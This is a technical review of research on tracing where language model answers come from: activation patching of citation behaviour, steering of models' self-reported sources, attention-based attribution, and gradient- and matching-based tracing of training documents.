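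Results also depend on how the researcher corrupts the input. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods, adding random noise to the name of a landmark or person and replacing the name with a similar one. In GPT-2 XL, the largest effects were two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. Noise also produced a clear peak in the middle layers, which almost disappeared with replacement. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it would never reach on real text. Even a state from a real sentence can be incompatible with its new surroundings, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which recommends copying unrelated states as a control and repeating the test on new examples.

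### What makes a model write a citation

Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching to study how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides whether to add a citation. They took single-fact questions from PopQA and ran each one twice, once with a short document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The irrelevant document stated the same kind of fact about something else, using names of the same length so that the tokens in the two runs lined up.

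Van Dort and Heuss prompted the model to cite the document only for information that came from it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. They then compared the logit of an opening bracket, which starts a citation, with that of a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. They used only examples that shared one sentence structure and in which the bracket had a clearly higher logit in one run and the full stop did in the other, so their results describe easy decisions.

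Van Dort and Heuss found three stages. In the first layer, the feed-forward part adds information to the word "Uganda" in the document, and the model carries this over to the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is the same in both runs, but copying the internal state at that second "Uganda" from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. They interpret this state as marking that the name has already appeared in the document.

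Many components in layers 10 to 20 then contribute to the decision to cite. Corrupting head 8 in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but no single clean component restored most of it, and a typical one restored 10% to 30%. This is the pattern one would expect if the model cites only when several conditions all hold.

In the last stage, the signals combine at the end of the answer, where later components raise the logit of the bracket above that of the full stop. Because the score uses only the difference between these two logits, it cannot always show whether a component raises the bracket's logit or lowers the full stop's. Patching each component separately also does not show which components pass information to which others, so the route from document to question to citation is partly inferred.

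Van Dort and Heuss then tested whether they could correct mistakes by strengthening or weakening the components they had found. Multiplying the outputs of components that promote citation by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Multiplying the outputs of necessary components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 spurious citations but made the answers slightly less accurate. With only 13 cases, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 40% and 90%. They do not report the effect of scaling randomly chosen components. In tests of ARC-JSD, a comparison with random components gave only modest support to its ranking of heads.

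When one setting was applied to all of PopQA, strengthening the components increased correct citations but also slightly increased spurious ones, and weakening them reduced both. This suggests that the intervention mostly changed how readily the model cites, and did less to help it distinguish correct citations from spurious ones. The best compromise was to strengthen the components by a factor of 1.1.

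On HotpotQA, whose questions need more than one document, a citation counted as correct only if the model cited all the required documents and no others. Multiplying by 1.2 raised the rate of correct citations from 0.001 to 0.024. With a factor of 1.3, the number of cases with both a correct answer and correct citations rose from 4 to 124 out of 6,808. Some citations failed only because of their format, such as "from Document 1" instead of a bracketed number. Even so, components that control whether a model cites its only document seem to help little when it has to choose among several.

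### Matching names

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on shortcuts, especially on whether the same name appears in the document and the question. If they are right, this would help explain post-rationalization.

The experiment supports part of this conclusion. Changing the state at "Uganda" in the question changed the citation, so the match between the names plays a causal role. But the relevant documents contained both the right name and the right answer, while the irrelevant ones contained neither. Patching can pick up the effect of any difference between the two prompts, so this pair could not show whether the name alone would have been enough. A better test would add a document such as "Uganda borders Kenya", which matches the name without giving the capital. If the same components still produced a citation, the evidence for a shortcut would be much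 stronger.

The study also did not trace how the model produced the answer. Llama can probably name Kampala as the capital of Uganda without any document, so it might not have taken the answer from the relevant document even when that document was provided. Van Dort and Heuss expected that, in a model that cites faithfully, the internal state at the answer word would be central to the decision to cite. They report a cluster of effects near the end of the answer, but the state at the answer word was not among the most decisive. They take this as a sign that citing and answering may be partly separate processes. Without tracing how the model computed the answer, they could not test how much the two processes overlap.

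### Asking the model where its answer came from

A user can ask a model whether it took an answer from a document or from its own knowledge. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) investigated what determines the reply in four open models, two from the OLMo family (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two from the Qwen3 family (8 and 32 billion). Each dialogue contained a one-sentence document and a question about a simple fact. After answering, the model had to respond to a second question by naming its source as "context" or "knowledge".

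| Document | Answer | Reported source |
|---|---|---|
| **The capital of France is Paris.** | Paris | context |
| **The capital of France is Tokyo.** | Tokyo | context |
| **The capital of Canada is Ottawa.** | Paris | knowledge |
| **Snow melted slowly on the hills.** | Paris | knowledge |

The researchers kept only runs that followed this pattern, usually at least 92% of them. All documents for one fact had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could copy parts of the KV cache (the stored keys and values of earlier tokens) from one run into the same positions in another. They did this after the model had finished its answer and before they asked about the source.

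A model asked for the source of its answer might check the document again before replying. To test this, Afendulev and colleagues removed the document from the cache or replaced it with a different one. None of the four models ever changed its reported source. A model that had answered "Tokyo" still reported "context" after its cached document was replaced with one about Canada. The replacement had worked, since the model could quote the new text in every eligible run. Giving a model a document that stated "Paris" after it had answered "Paris" from memory also never made it report "context".

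Despite these results, the document may still have influenced the answer. The model had already written the answer, and the cache for the question and answer still contained whatever the model had taken from the original document.

To test whether the report depended on this stored information, the researchers paired runs with the same question and answer but different documents. They copied the keys and values for the question and answer from one run into the other and left the second run's document in place. In every eligible case, all four models then reported the source that matched the copied cache. Copying from a run with the same kind of document never changed the report. The question and answer had the same wording in both runs, so neither the answer's text nor the document left in place can explain the change.

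On three of the four models, copying the question's cache alone changed 75% to 100% of reports, while copying the answer's cache alone changed at most 3%. On the fourth, the largest OLMo model, copying the question's cache alone changed only 30% of reports when the original document was irrelevant, and copying the answer's cache alone changed 59% when the original document was supportive. Much of the information about the document thus seems to reach the question's tokens before the answer begins.

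### Steering the report

Afendulev and colleagues next looked for a more specific change that would have the same effect as a transplant. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated the average difference between the value vectors $V$ in runs with a supporting document and those with an irrelevant one, separately for the question and the answer:

$$d_\ell=\operatorname{mean}\big(V_\ell^{\text{supporting}}-V_\ell^{\text{irrelevant}}\big),\qquad V'_\ell=V_\ell\pm\alpha\,d_\ell.$$

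Adding $d_\ell$ makes the stored values more like those from a run with a supporting document, and subtracting it does the reverse. The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a value of 1 matches the average natural difference. The researchers calculated the directions on some kinds of facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, and tested them on others, such as painters and inventors. They did this only on the two smaller models. The table gives the share of reports that changed.

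| Document and intended report | Model | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ | $\alpha=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Irrelevant, change to "context"** | OLMo-3-7B | 42.6% | 100% | 100% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 4.9% | 100% | 100% |
| **False fact, change to "knowledge"** | OLMo-3-7B | 0% | 60.5% | 100% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 12.5% | 100% | 100% |

Random directions of the same length changed at most 1.1% of reports at these strengths. After steering, the models could still repeat their answers and quote the document, at least at the settings where this was checked. General disruption of the models is therefore unlikely to explain the effect. But reliable steering required a change two or three times as large as the average natural one, so the table alone doesn't show that the models normally rely on these directions.

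A further experiment gives better evidence for that. This time the researchers fitted directions for the keys as well as the values. They transplanted the whole cache for the question and answer, then restored only the part along the fitted directions to its original value. The share of reports that changed fell from 100% to 1.1% on OLMo and to 0% on Qwen. As a control, they restored other directions that accounted for a similar amount of the difference between the runs, and the transplant still changed 100% of reports on OLMo and 94.7% on Qwen. Copying only the part along the fitted directions, at its natural strength, changed 97.9% of reports on OLMo and 100% on Qwen.

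Most of these experiments used single sentences as documents, but the researchers repeated the main ones with Wikipedia paragraphs from the DynamicQA dataset. After they removed or replaced a paragraph with a false fact, the models still reported "context" in 98.4% to 100% of cases. Transplanting the cache for the question and answer made the report follow the source run in 97.2% to 100% of cases. They did not repeat the steering experiments on these paragraphs.

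### Evidence that was available and evidence that was used

The cached state that determines the report could record that the model used the document, or only that a document with relevant information was available. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not distinguish these possibilities, which limits what the study can show about faithful citations.

The researchers had checked that each model could name Paris as the capital of France without an informative document. A model that received "The capital of France is Paris" and answered "Paris" could therefore have taken the answer from the document or from memory. The researchers expected it to report "context", but the experiment does not show that this report was true. They derived the steering directions by comparing supporting documents with irrelevant ones, which differ in whether evidence is available even if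 the model answers from memory in both cases.

The researchers also tried to vary only whether the model used the document, by giving it the same false document and telling it either to follow the document or to prefer its own knowledge. But the answers also differed, for example "Tokyo" in one run and "Paris" in the other, so the new directions could reflect the content of the answer. When the researchers changed only the values for the answer, the new directions were better than the original ones at removing a report of "context" on Qwen. For documents that stated the true fact, they changed 77.3% of reports, compared with 23.9% for the original directions. On OLMo, the new directions were slightly worse on the same test, at 30.7% against 37.5%. These results do not identify a separate signal for whether the model used the document.

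Steering the model while it writes the answer provides some evidence that the directions are connected to which source it uses. Afendulev and colleagues gave the models a false document and steered them with the original directions as they processed the question and wrote the answer. The models were also told to do the opposite of what the steering encouraged. Steering towards memory changed 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's from the document's version to the remembered one. Steering towards the document changed 85% of OLMo's and 73% of Qwen's the other way. Random directions changed at most 4.1% of answers, except in the test of steering OLMo towards the document, where they changed 24%.

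So the same directions can affect both the answer and the later report, but this doesn't establish that they record whether the model used a document. A model may be more likely to use a document it represents as relevant, so a direction that changes only that representation would also change the answer.

The study is good evidence that a model's report can depend on something that happened while it was answering. This makes such reports more informative than a fresh comparison of the answer with the document. But the researchers selected runs in which the report matched their expectations, so the results cannot show how often reports are correct in ordinary use. A report of "context", like the output of the probe trained on AttriWiki, does not identify a passage.

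### Separate circuits for context and memory

A circuit is a set of model components and connections that together perform a task. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* looked for one circuit that a model uses to answer from a document and another that it uses to answer from memory. The paper studied Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, and later repeated part of the work on Llama-3-70B.

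A language model wrote a short text for each of 1,000 questions. To make the tested models answer from the text, the experiment replaced the true answer with a similar false one. For example, a text about Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica, placed it in Africa. To make the models answer from memory, the experiment replaced the answer, here "Antarctica", with a dash.

One experiment copied the output of one component from a run with a corrupted question and text into a normal run, and reset the other components so that only the direct effect on the next word remained. For answers from the document, corrupting about ten attention heads together reduced the average probability of the model's original answer to below 5%. For answers from memory, reaching a low probability required corrupting more than 30 heads, and the feed-forward parts mattered more.

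The researchers describe the overlap between the circuits as low, but in their lists for Llama-3-8B, 6 of the 14 heads in the context circuit are also among the 83 heads in the memory circuit. One of these six, head 24 in layer 17, is one of two Llama heads that they present as attending cleanly to the answer in the document. The circuits are different, but the model may not be using the context every time a head from the context circuit is active.

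Disabling the circuits greatly reduced accuracy on other questions. With the context circuit disabled, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with altered documents, fell from 0.84 to 0.12. Disabling the memory circuit reduced accuracy on 200 held-out questions from 0.72 to 0.21. The researchers could also shift a model from memory towards the context. Strengthening attention to the answer's position in the document did this for 92% of the memory questions, and disabling the main feed-forward parts of the memory circuit did it for 68%. The answer's position contained a dash, so it is not obvious what a correct answer from the context would have been.

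### AttnAttrib

Some heads in the context circuit put most of their attention on the answer's words in the document. The researchers used this to build an attribution method called AttnAttrib. Instead of averaging attention over many heads, it reads a single head from the context circuit:

1. The program records the head's attention over the document for each token of the answer.
2. It finds the sentence that contains the highest attention weight for that token.
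3. It ranks these sentences by their highest weight and returns the top few.

This adds almost no computation, because the model calculates the attention weights anyway. The patching experiments need to be run only once per model, and 200 examples gave nearly the same circuit as 1,000.

On four sets of questions, AttnAttrib found the marked source more accurately than asking the model, comparing sentence embeddings, or using gradients. On HotpotQA questions that needed only one step, its F1 was about 20% higher than the other methods'. Because these tests use marked sources, they measure whether a source supports the answer.

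On HotpotQA, F1 fell from 0.59 for one-step questions to 0.43 for five-step questions on Llama-3-8B, and from 0.57 to 0.36 on Vicuna, though some step counts had few examples. F1 was only 0.14 on yes-or-no comparison questions, because the word "yes" usually isn't copied from the text and a head that locates copied words has little to find. It rose to 0.48 when the researchers had the model include supporting words from the document in its answer.

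### Attention to an answer the model does not use

When the models answered from memory, the attribution head still gave high attention to the place in the document where the answer would have been. This failure is the most important result for activation tracing. For the question about Vinson Massif, AttnAttrib would cite the sentence with the dash as the source of "Antarctica". That sentence doesn't contain the answer, so it could not have supplied it and can't confirm it for a reader who checks the citation.

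A tracing method chosen through causal experiments can therefore still identify the wrong source for a particular answer. The experiments showed that the head is important when a model answers from the document, but not that the model is doing so whenever attention from this head is high.

The example is weaker evidence about ordinary documents, which rarely contain a dash where a fact should be. The head may have learned to find the place where an answer belongs, or an unexpected dash may attract attention for some other reason. The text also mentioned the Ellsworth Mountains and an icy landscape, which might have helped the model recall Antarctica even though those sentences didn't name it. A more useful test would leave a real answer in the text and find cases where the model didn't use it. If attention remained as high in those cases, a user could not tell from attention whether the model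 had used a passage or only located it.

A passage could receive high attention but have little effect on the final word in two ways. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes earlier findings that attention heads can fail to retain the text they attended to, and that feed-forward layers can overwrite it with knowledge from training. In AttnAttrib, adding the passage that the head had found to the prompt improved answer accuracy by up to 9%, which suggests that a model can locate useful evidence without making full use of it.

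### Heads that change roles

The same head can also have different effects on different texts. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested a small model, Gemma-2b, on questions about capital cities. The prompt contained either a single sentence with the wrong capital or a coherent paragraph that presented the same error with supporting details.

They disabled individual heads and measured how the probability of the false capital changed. With the single sentence, disabling any of the four most influential heads raised that probability by 0.11 to 0.18. With the paragraph, disabling two of these heads also raised it, but disabling the other two lowered it by 0.17 and 0.13. Someone who had tested only single sentences would have predicted the wrong direction for two of the four heads.

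Interventions that work separately can also become less effective when more of them are combined. When Gemma-2b received a misleading paragraph, the probability of the true capital was 0.03. Intervening on the most effective head raised it to 0.12, and intervening on the top three raised it to 0.24, but intervening on the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li, Chen and Tong suggest that changing an earlier head alters the input to later heads and therefore what they do. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) concludes that changing a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source.

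These results are a reason for caution about van Dort and Heuss's components and the single head in AttnAttrib, because researchers identified both on short texts with simple facts. Afendulev and colleagues' replication on Wikipedia paragraphs is more reassuring, but they transplanted the whole question-and-answer cache, which does not depend on any one head keeping its role.

### From short answers to long ones

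Most of the answers in these experiments were a name or a short phrase. Afendulev and colleagues used dialogues of fewer than 300 tokens in their main tests, and van Dort and Heuss used one document and one fact at a time. The largest model in any of these patching studies had 70 billion parameters. These limits matter little for findings that a method can fail, since one model that attends strongly to evidence without using it is enough to show that high attention does not prove use. But claims that a particular head or direction identifies the source need new tests for each model and kind of answer.

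Tests of AttnAttrib on longer outputs used 1,000 examples from each of two datasets, CNN DailyMail and a version of Natural Questions with long answers. Deleting the sentences AttnAttrib selected changed the log-probability of the output more than deleting those selected by other methods, which is evidence that the sentences AttnAttrib selected contributed causally to the output.

But the prompts required the models to answer with exact sentences from the document. When asked which two regions grow most of China's rice, the model copied the top of the Wikipedia page, including its navigation text. As with QuoteSum, copying makes the source easy to find. The yes-or-no questions, where AttnAttrib did badly, may better indicate how well it would trace conclusions that a model has put in its own words or drawn from several passages.

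The best head may also change as an answer gets longer, so a head that works well for the first sentence could work poorly for the fifth. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) describes a system that identifies the active heads again whenever the model has to retrieve information from its context, instead of using a fixed set.

Researchers could apply activation patching to long answers by rerunning the model on its original answer while replacing the keys and values of one passage at a time. The change in each sentence's probability would measure that passage's effect. They would need a replacement of the same length for every passage, and would also have to replace the cached states of later passages and the question, which may already contain information from the replaced passage. Earlier sentences in the answer could also hide a passage's effect, as they do in a deletion test.

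## Tests with known training documents

When a user asks a question without supplying documents, the model has no passage to attend to. Whatever a training document contributed to the answer is in the model's parameters, which training on all the other documents also adjusted. Activations can show which heads and layers mattered for the answer, but no attention weight or hidden state corresponds to a particular training document.

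Researchers therefore score the training documents separately, in one of three ways. Text matching compares the wording of the answer with that of each document. Representation similarity runs the model on the answer and on each document and compares the hidden states. Influence estimates use gradients to predict how the answer's probability would change if the model had been trained without the document. Only influence estimates are meant to measure causal contribution. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses representation similarity, which it labels "Similarity not causation", and makes no claim about training influence.

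### Estimating influence from gradients

Measuring a document's effect directly would mean training the model again without it. An influence function estimates the effect from the finished model. Let $L(q)$ be the model's loss on a question and its answer, $L(z)$ its loss on training document $z$, and $\nabla$ the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The estimate is

$$I(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

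A document scores high if a parameter change that makes the document more probable also makes the answer more probable. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction of parameter space. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which a change would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the training data.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient for the answer is $(2,1)$, and the gradients for documents A and B are $(1,1)$ and $(0,3)$. Without $H$, both documents score 3. If the loss curves four times as sharply along the second parameter as along the first, A scores $2+\tfrac14=2.25$ and B scores $\tfrac34=0.75$.

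For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ has a billion rows and a billion columns, so practical methods approximate it. TracIn, an older method, leaves out $H$ and adds up the products of the gradients at several points during training.

The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that developers rarely train neural networks that far, and that the usual fixes make the formula estimate something other than the effect of removing a document. Even a perfect estimate of that effect would have limits, because the effect varies randomly between training runs, and removing one document at a time can miss the combined effect of several, as with the two passages that report the same election result.

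### Stating a fact and changing the answer

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) introduced fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that taught a model a fact. They fine-tuned a small model, mT5, on Wikipedia sentences and kept the facts it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They treated the sentences that stated each fact as its source.

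Each method's score is its mean reciprocal rank, which gives 100 points if a true source is ranked first, 50 if the highest-ranked true source is second, and so on. BM25 scored 77.6, similarity of hidden states 64.3 and TracIn 48.6. The hidden-state method did best with the model's embedding layer, so much of its success probably came from matching words.

The order reversed on invented facts, where TracIn scored 100, hidden states 99.6 and BM25 87.7. Each invented entity had several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", which made word matching harder. The model also could not have learned these facts before fine-tuning. With real facts, it may already have been close to the right answer, which would leave little change for a gradient method to detect.

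Akyürek and colleagues had each method choose from the true sources and about 300 other examples, which is much easier than searching a whole training set. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues reran the gradient method from *TRAK* (2023) in both settings. Its mean reciprocal rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.401 with 300 other examples and 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

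Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages and developed an influence method called TrackStar. For 5,415 facts, they checked whether any of the ten documents that each method ranked highest stated the fact. They also measured how much these documents changed the model's prediction by training the finished model for one more step on each document separately, recording the change in the probability of the right answer, and averaging the changes.

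| Method | Wikipedia: fact found in top ten | Wikipedia: change in probability | Web passages: fact found in top ten | Web passages: change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BM25** | 77.3% | +0.41% | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| **Gecko text embeddings** | 79.4% | +0.31% | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| **TrackStar** | 49.6% | +0.90% | 51.5% | +2.11% |

TrackStar was much better than BM25 at finding documents that change the prediction, but much worse at finding documents that state the fact. Better text matching would not let BM25 match TrackStar's effect on predictions, because even the Wikipedia sentences annotated as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%.

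The gap shows that a document can support an answer without being among those that would change the model most. The model may still have learned the fact from such documents, since one more page about a well-known fact may change little even if these pages together caused the answer. The measure also favours TrackStar, which uses gradients from the finished model and so comes close to predicting the effect of one more training step.

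TrackStar's top-ranked documents suggest that a document may influence a prediction without stating the fact. When the model completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa", the top document was about a professor whose first name was also Alemayehu. The document does not mention Shumye's death, but it could strengthen a link between the name and Ethiopia. For a Dutch writer's native language, the top document stated that he was born in Amsterdam. Some results had no apparent connection to the fact, such as a podcast about comics for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit.

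As the models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and trained for longer, TrackStar gave higher ranks to documents that stated the fact. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that better models rely more on explicit statements. All three models are small by current standards, so it is unclear how far the trend continues.

### Verbatim matches in the training data

Influence methods need a gradient for every document, which is impractical for trillions of tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for exact phrases in the training data. It was built for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The largest model's data consists of 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens.

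The system stores a sorted list of every position in the training data, ordered by the text that follows it. It can then look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. When the model has written an answer, OLMoTrace works as follows:

1. It finds the longest phrases in the answer that occur word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps those that are least probable as combinations of separate words, which favours long phrases with rare words. The number it keeps is about 5% of the number of tokens in the answer.
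3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It ranks these documents by BM25 against the whole question and answer.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a 458-token answer. Liu and colleagues chose exact matching because they assumed that documents with the same wording are likely to be influential, but they did not test this by removing any of those documents. They warn users not to interpret a retrieved document as a cause of the answer, or as supporting evidence or a citation for it.

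That warning applies to both meanings of attribution. A phrase may occur in hundreds of documents, but the system shows ten, and the model could have written the phrase without any of them by combining patterns from elsewhere. The phrase can also appear on a page that rejects the claim. OLMoTrace can still help with fact checking, as Liu and colleagues suggest, because it shows the user a page and often its web address, but the user has to judge what the page says.

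The absence of a match is also weak evidence, because a small change in wording can prevent one. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of 7 tokens, but on pieces longer than 15 it fell 30 to 45 points behind a rival method in mean reciprocal rank. Each new name split the code into short fragments that many documents shared.

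Outsiders can't run such a search on most commercial models. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that commercial services do not disclose their training data.

### Invented encyclopedia articles

Nobody can be sure which documents taught a model a real fact. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) avoided this problem in *DataDignity* by using 3,537 encyclopedia articles about fictional people, places and things. They further trained nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on these articles and rewritten versions of them. They then asked the models short-answer questions and tested whether each attribution method could find the article behind each response.

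The candidates included decoys that kept an article's topic, name and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer. The researchers also disguised the questions, for example by adding unrelated text or replacing words according to a code.

Their activation-based method, SteerFuse, represents each document $D$ by the average hidden state $v_D$ that the model produces when it reads the document. It represents the response by adding up the vectors $W_{y_i}$ that the model's final step uses to score each answer token $y_i$, and compares the two:

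$$s(D)=\cos\Big(\sum_i W_{y_i},\,v_D\Big).$$

A high score means that the document's hidden states point towards the words of the answer. SteerFuse combines this score with a comparison of text embeddings. A separate method, ScoringModel, is a small network trained on known pairs of responses and articles, with decoys as incorrect matches. It can use hidden states, text embeddings or both.

The table shows how often a correct article or rewritten version was among the top ten, as a percentage averaged over the nine models.

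| Question | Best retrieval baseline | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| **Words replaced** | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| **Set in a role play** | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| **Unrelated text added** | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| **Asked indirectly** | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| **Average** | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

These figures use the best of eleven baselines for each model and type of question. In another version of the paper, Li and colleagues report seven baselines, the strongest scoring 35.0, and the same 52.2 for ScoringModel. BM25 is not among the eleven, a serious omission because it did so well in earlier fact-tracing tests.

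SteerFuse's lead over the baselines is weak evidence that activations help. According to Li and colleagues, about 96% of the gain from combining the two scores came from text embeddings. The activation score helped most when the words had been replaced, adding about 7.5 points, but SteerFuse still did worse than the best baseline there. ScoringModel gives better evidence, because on those same questions, versions that used only hidden states found the article more than three times as often as versions that used only text embeddings.

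DataDignity's ground truth establishes provenance, meaning that the researchers know which article contains the fact. If a model gives an invented detail that it could hardly have guessed, it almost certainly learned the detail from the article and its rewritten versions as a group. But the test counts any of those versions as correct, so it cannot show which one affected the answer. The label also stays the same if the model answers wrongly. Li and colleagues did not define the right answers by retraining the model without an article. They write that a high rank is evidence of support and "not a definitive causal claim".

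SteerFuse uses hidden states from a new reading of each document, so it does not trace how the model produced its answer either. It could give a high score to a document the model never saw in training.

### Removing documents and training again

Sindlinger and colleagues trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text after removing every sentence that named both parts of a fact, such as "Warsaw" and "Poland". For less common names, they also removed sentences that named only one of the two. On 3,221 facts with enough mentions in the full text, accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5% to 17.3%. In a similar test on a collection of openly licensed texts, it fell by 3.7 points.

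The net change was small because losses and gains partly cancelled out. The filtered Wikipedia model got 261 facts wrong that the full model had learned, but it got others right that the full model had missed. For instance, removing sentences about Warsaw made "Warsaw" a less likely wrong answer to questions about other capitals. A document can therefore contribute to errors about facts that it never mentions.

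The researchers then took the facts that had depended on the removed sentences and tested whether influence estimates pointed to those sentences. At most 26% of the top ten sentences from Wikipedia contained both parts of the fact, compared with at most 35% from the other collection. With one of the methods, 66% of the top Wikipedia sentences contained only one part. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

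This could mean that the estimates were poor, or that sentences about Paris alone do help a model answer "Paris". Chang and colleagues' examples make the second explanation plausible, but testing it would require retraining the model without the sentences that the method ranked highest. Results on grammar varied widely. For sentences with words such as "himself", influence estimates reached only 30%, while BM25 found the right kind of sentence every time.

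*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* includes a test of this kind, but first uses invented facts to find out why influence estimates fail. TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but less than 10% when 50 documents did. Adding decoys that copied the form of the question reduced TRAK's score almost to zero.

Part of the problem is saturation, as with gradients for passages in the context. For a correct token with probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss is related to that of the negative log-odds by

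$$\nabla\big(-\log p\big)=(1-p)\,\nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big).$$

At $p=0.99$, the usual gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. Averaging over a long document then dilutes the remaining signal. In a test with decoys, using log-odds and keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of right documents that one simple gradient method found from 1% to 100%.

The change to log-odds also helped when the researchers removed the highest-ranked documents from Akyürek and colleagues' Wikipedia data and trained again. When they removed the most documents, TRAK's rankings produced a larger drop in accuracy, 40% instead of 8%. For EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more closely, the drop was 46% with both changes, up from 30%. This is good evidence that a well-designed influence estimate can find documents that matter, at least for facts learned in fine-tuning.

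Representation similarity did badly in all the tests on invented facts, but the study reports removal results only for gradient methods and BM25. The version tested also used only the last token's hidden state in the final layer, while Akyürek and colleagues got their best results with the earliest layer. So the study does not show that representation similarity in general is worse at predicting the effect of removal.

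Other recent work does not settle the question. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions did poorly across several tasks and recommended more research on representation-based methods. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, found that no single method was best at all three tasks: selecting training data, filtering harmful text and tracing facts. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

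Direct tests also take a lot of compute. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples individually from the training data of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. To average out the randomness of training, it used 50 random seeds for the full dataset and for each of the 50 reduced datasets, which required 2,550 training runs.
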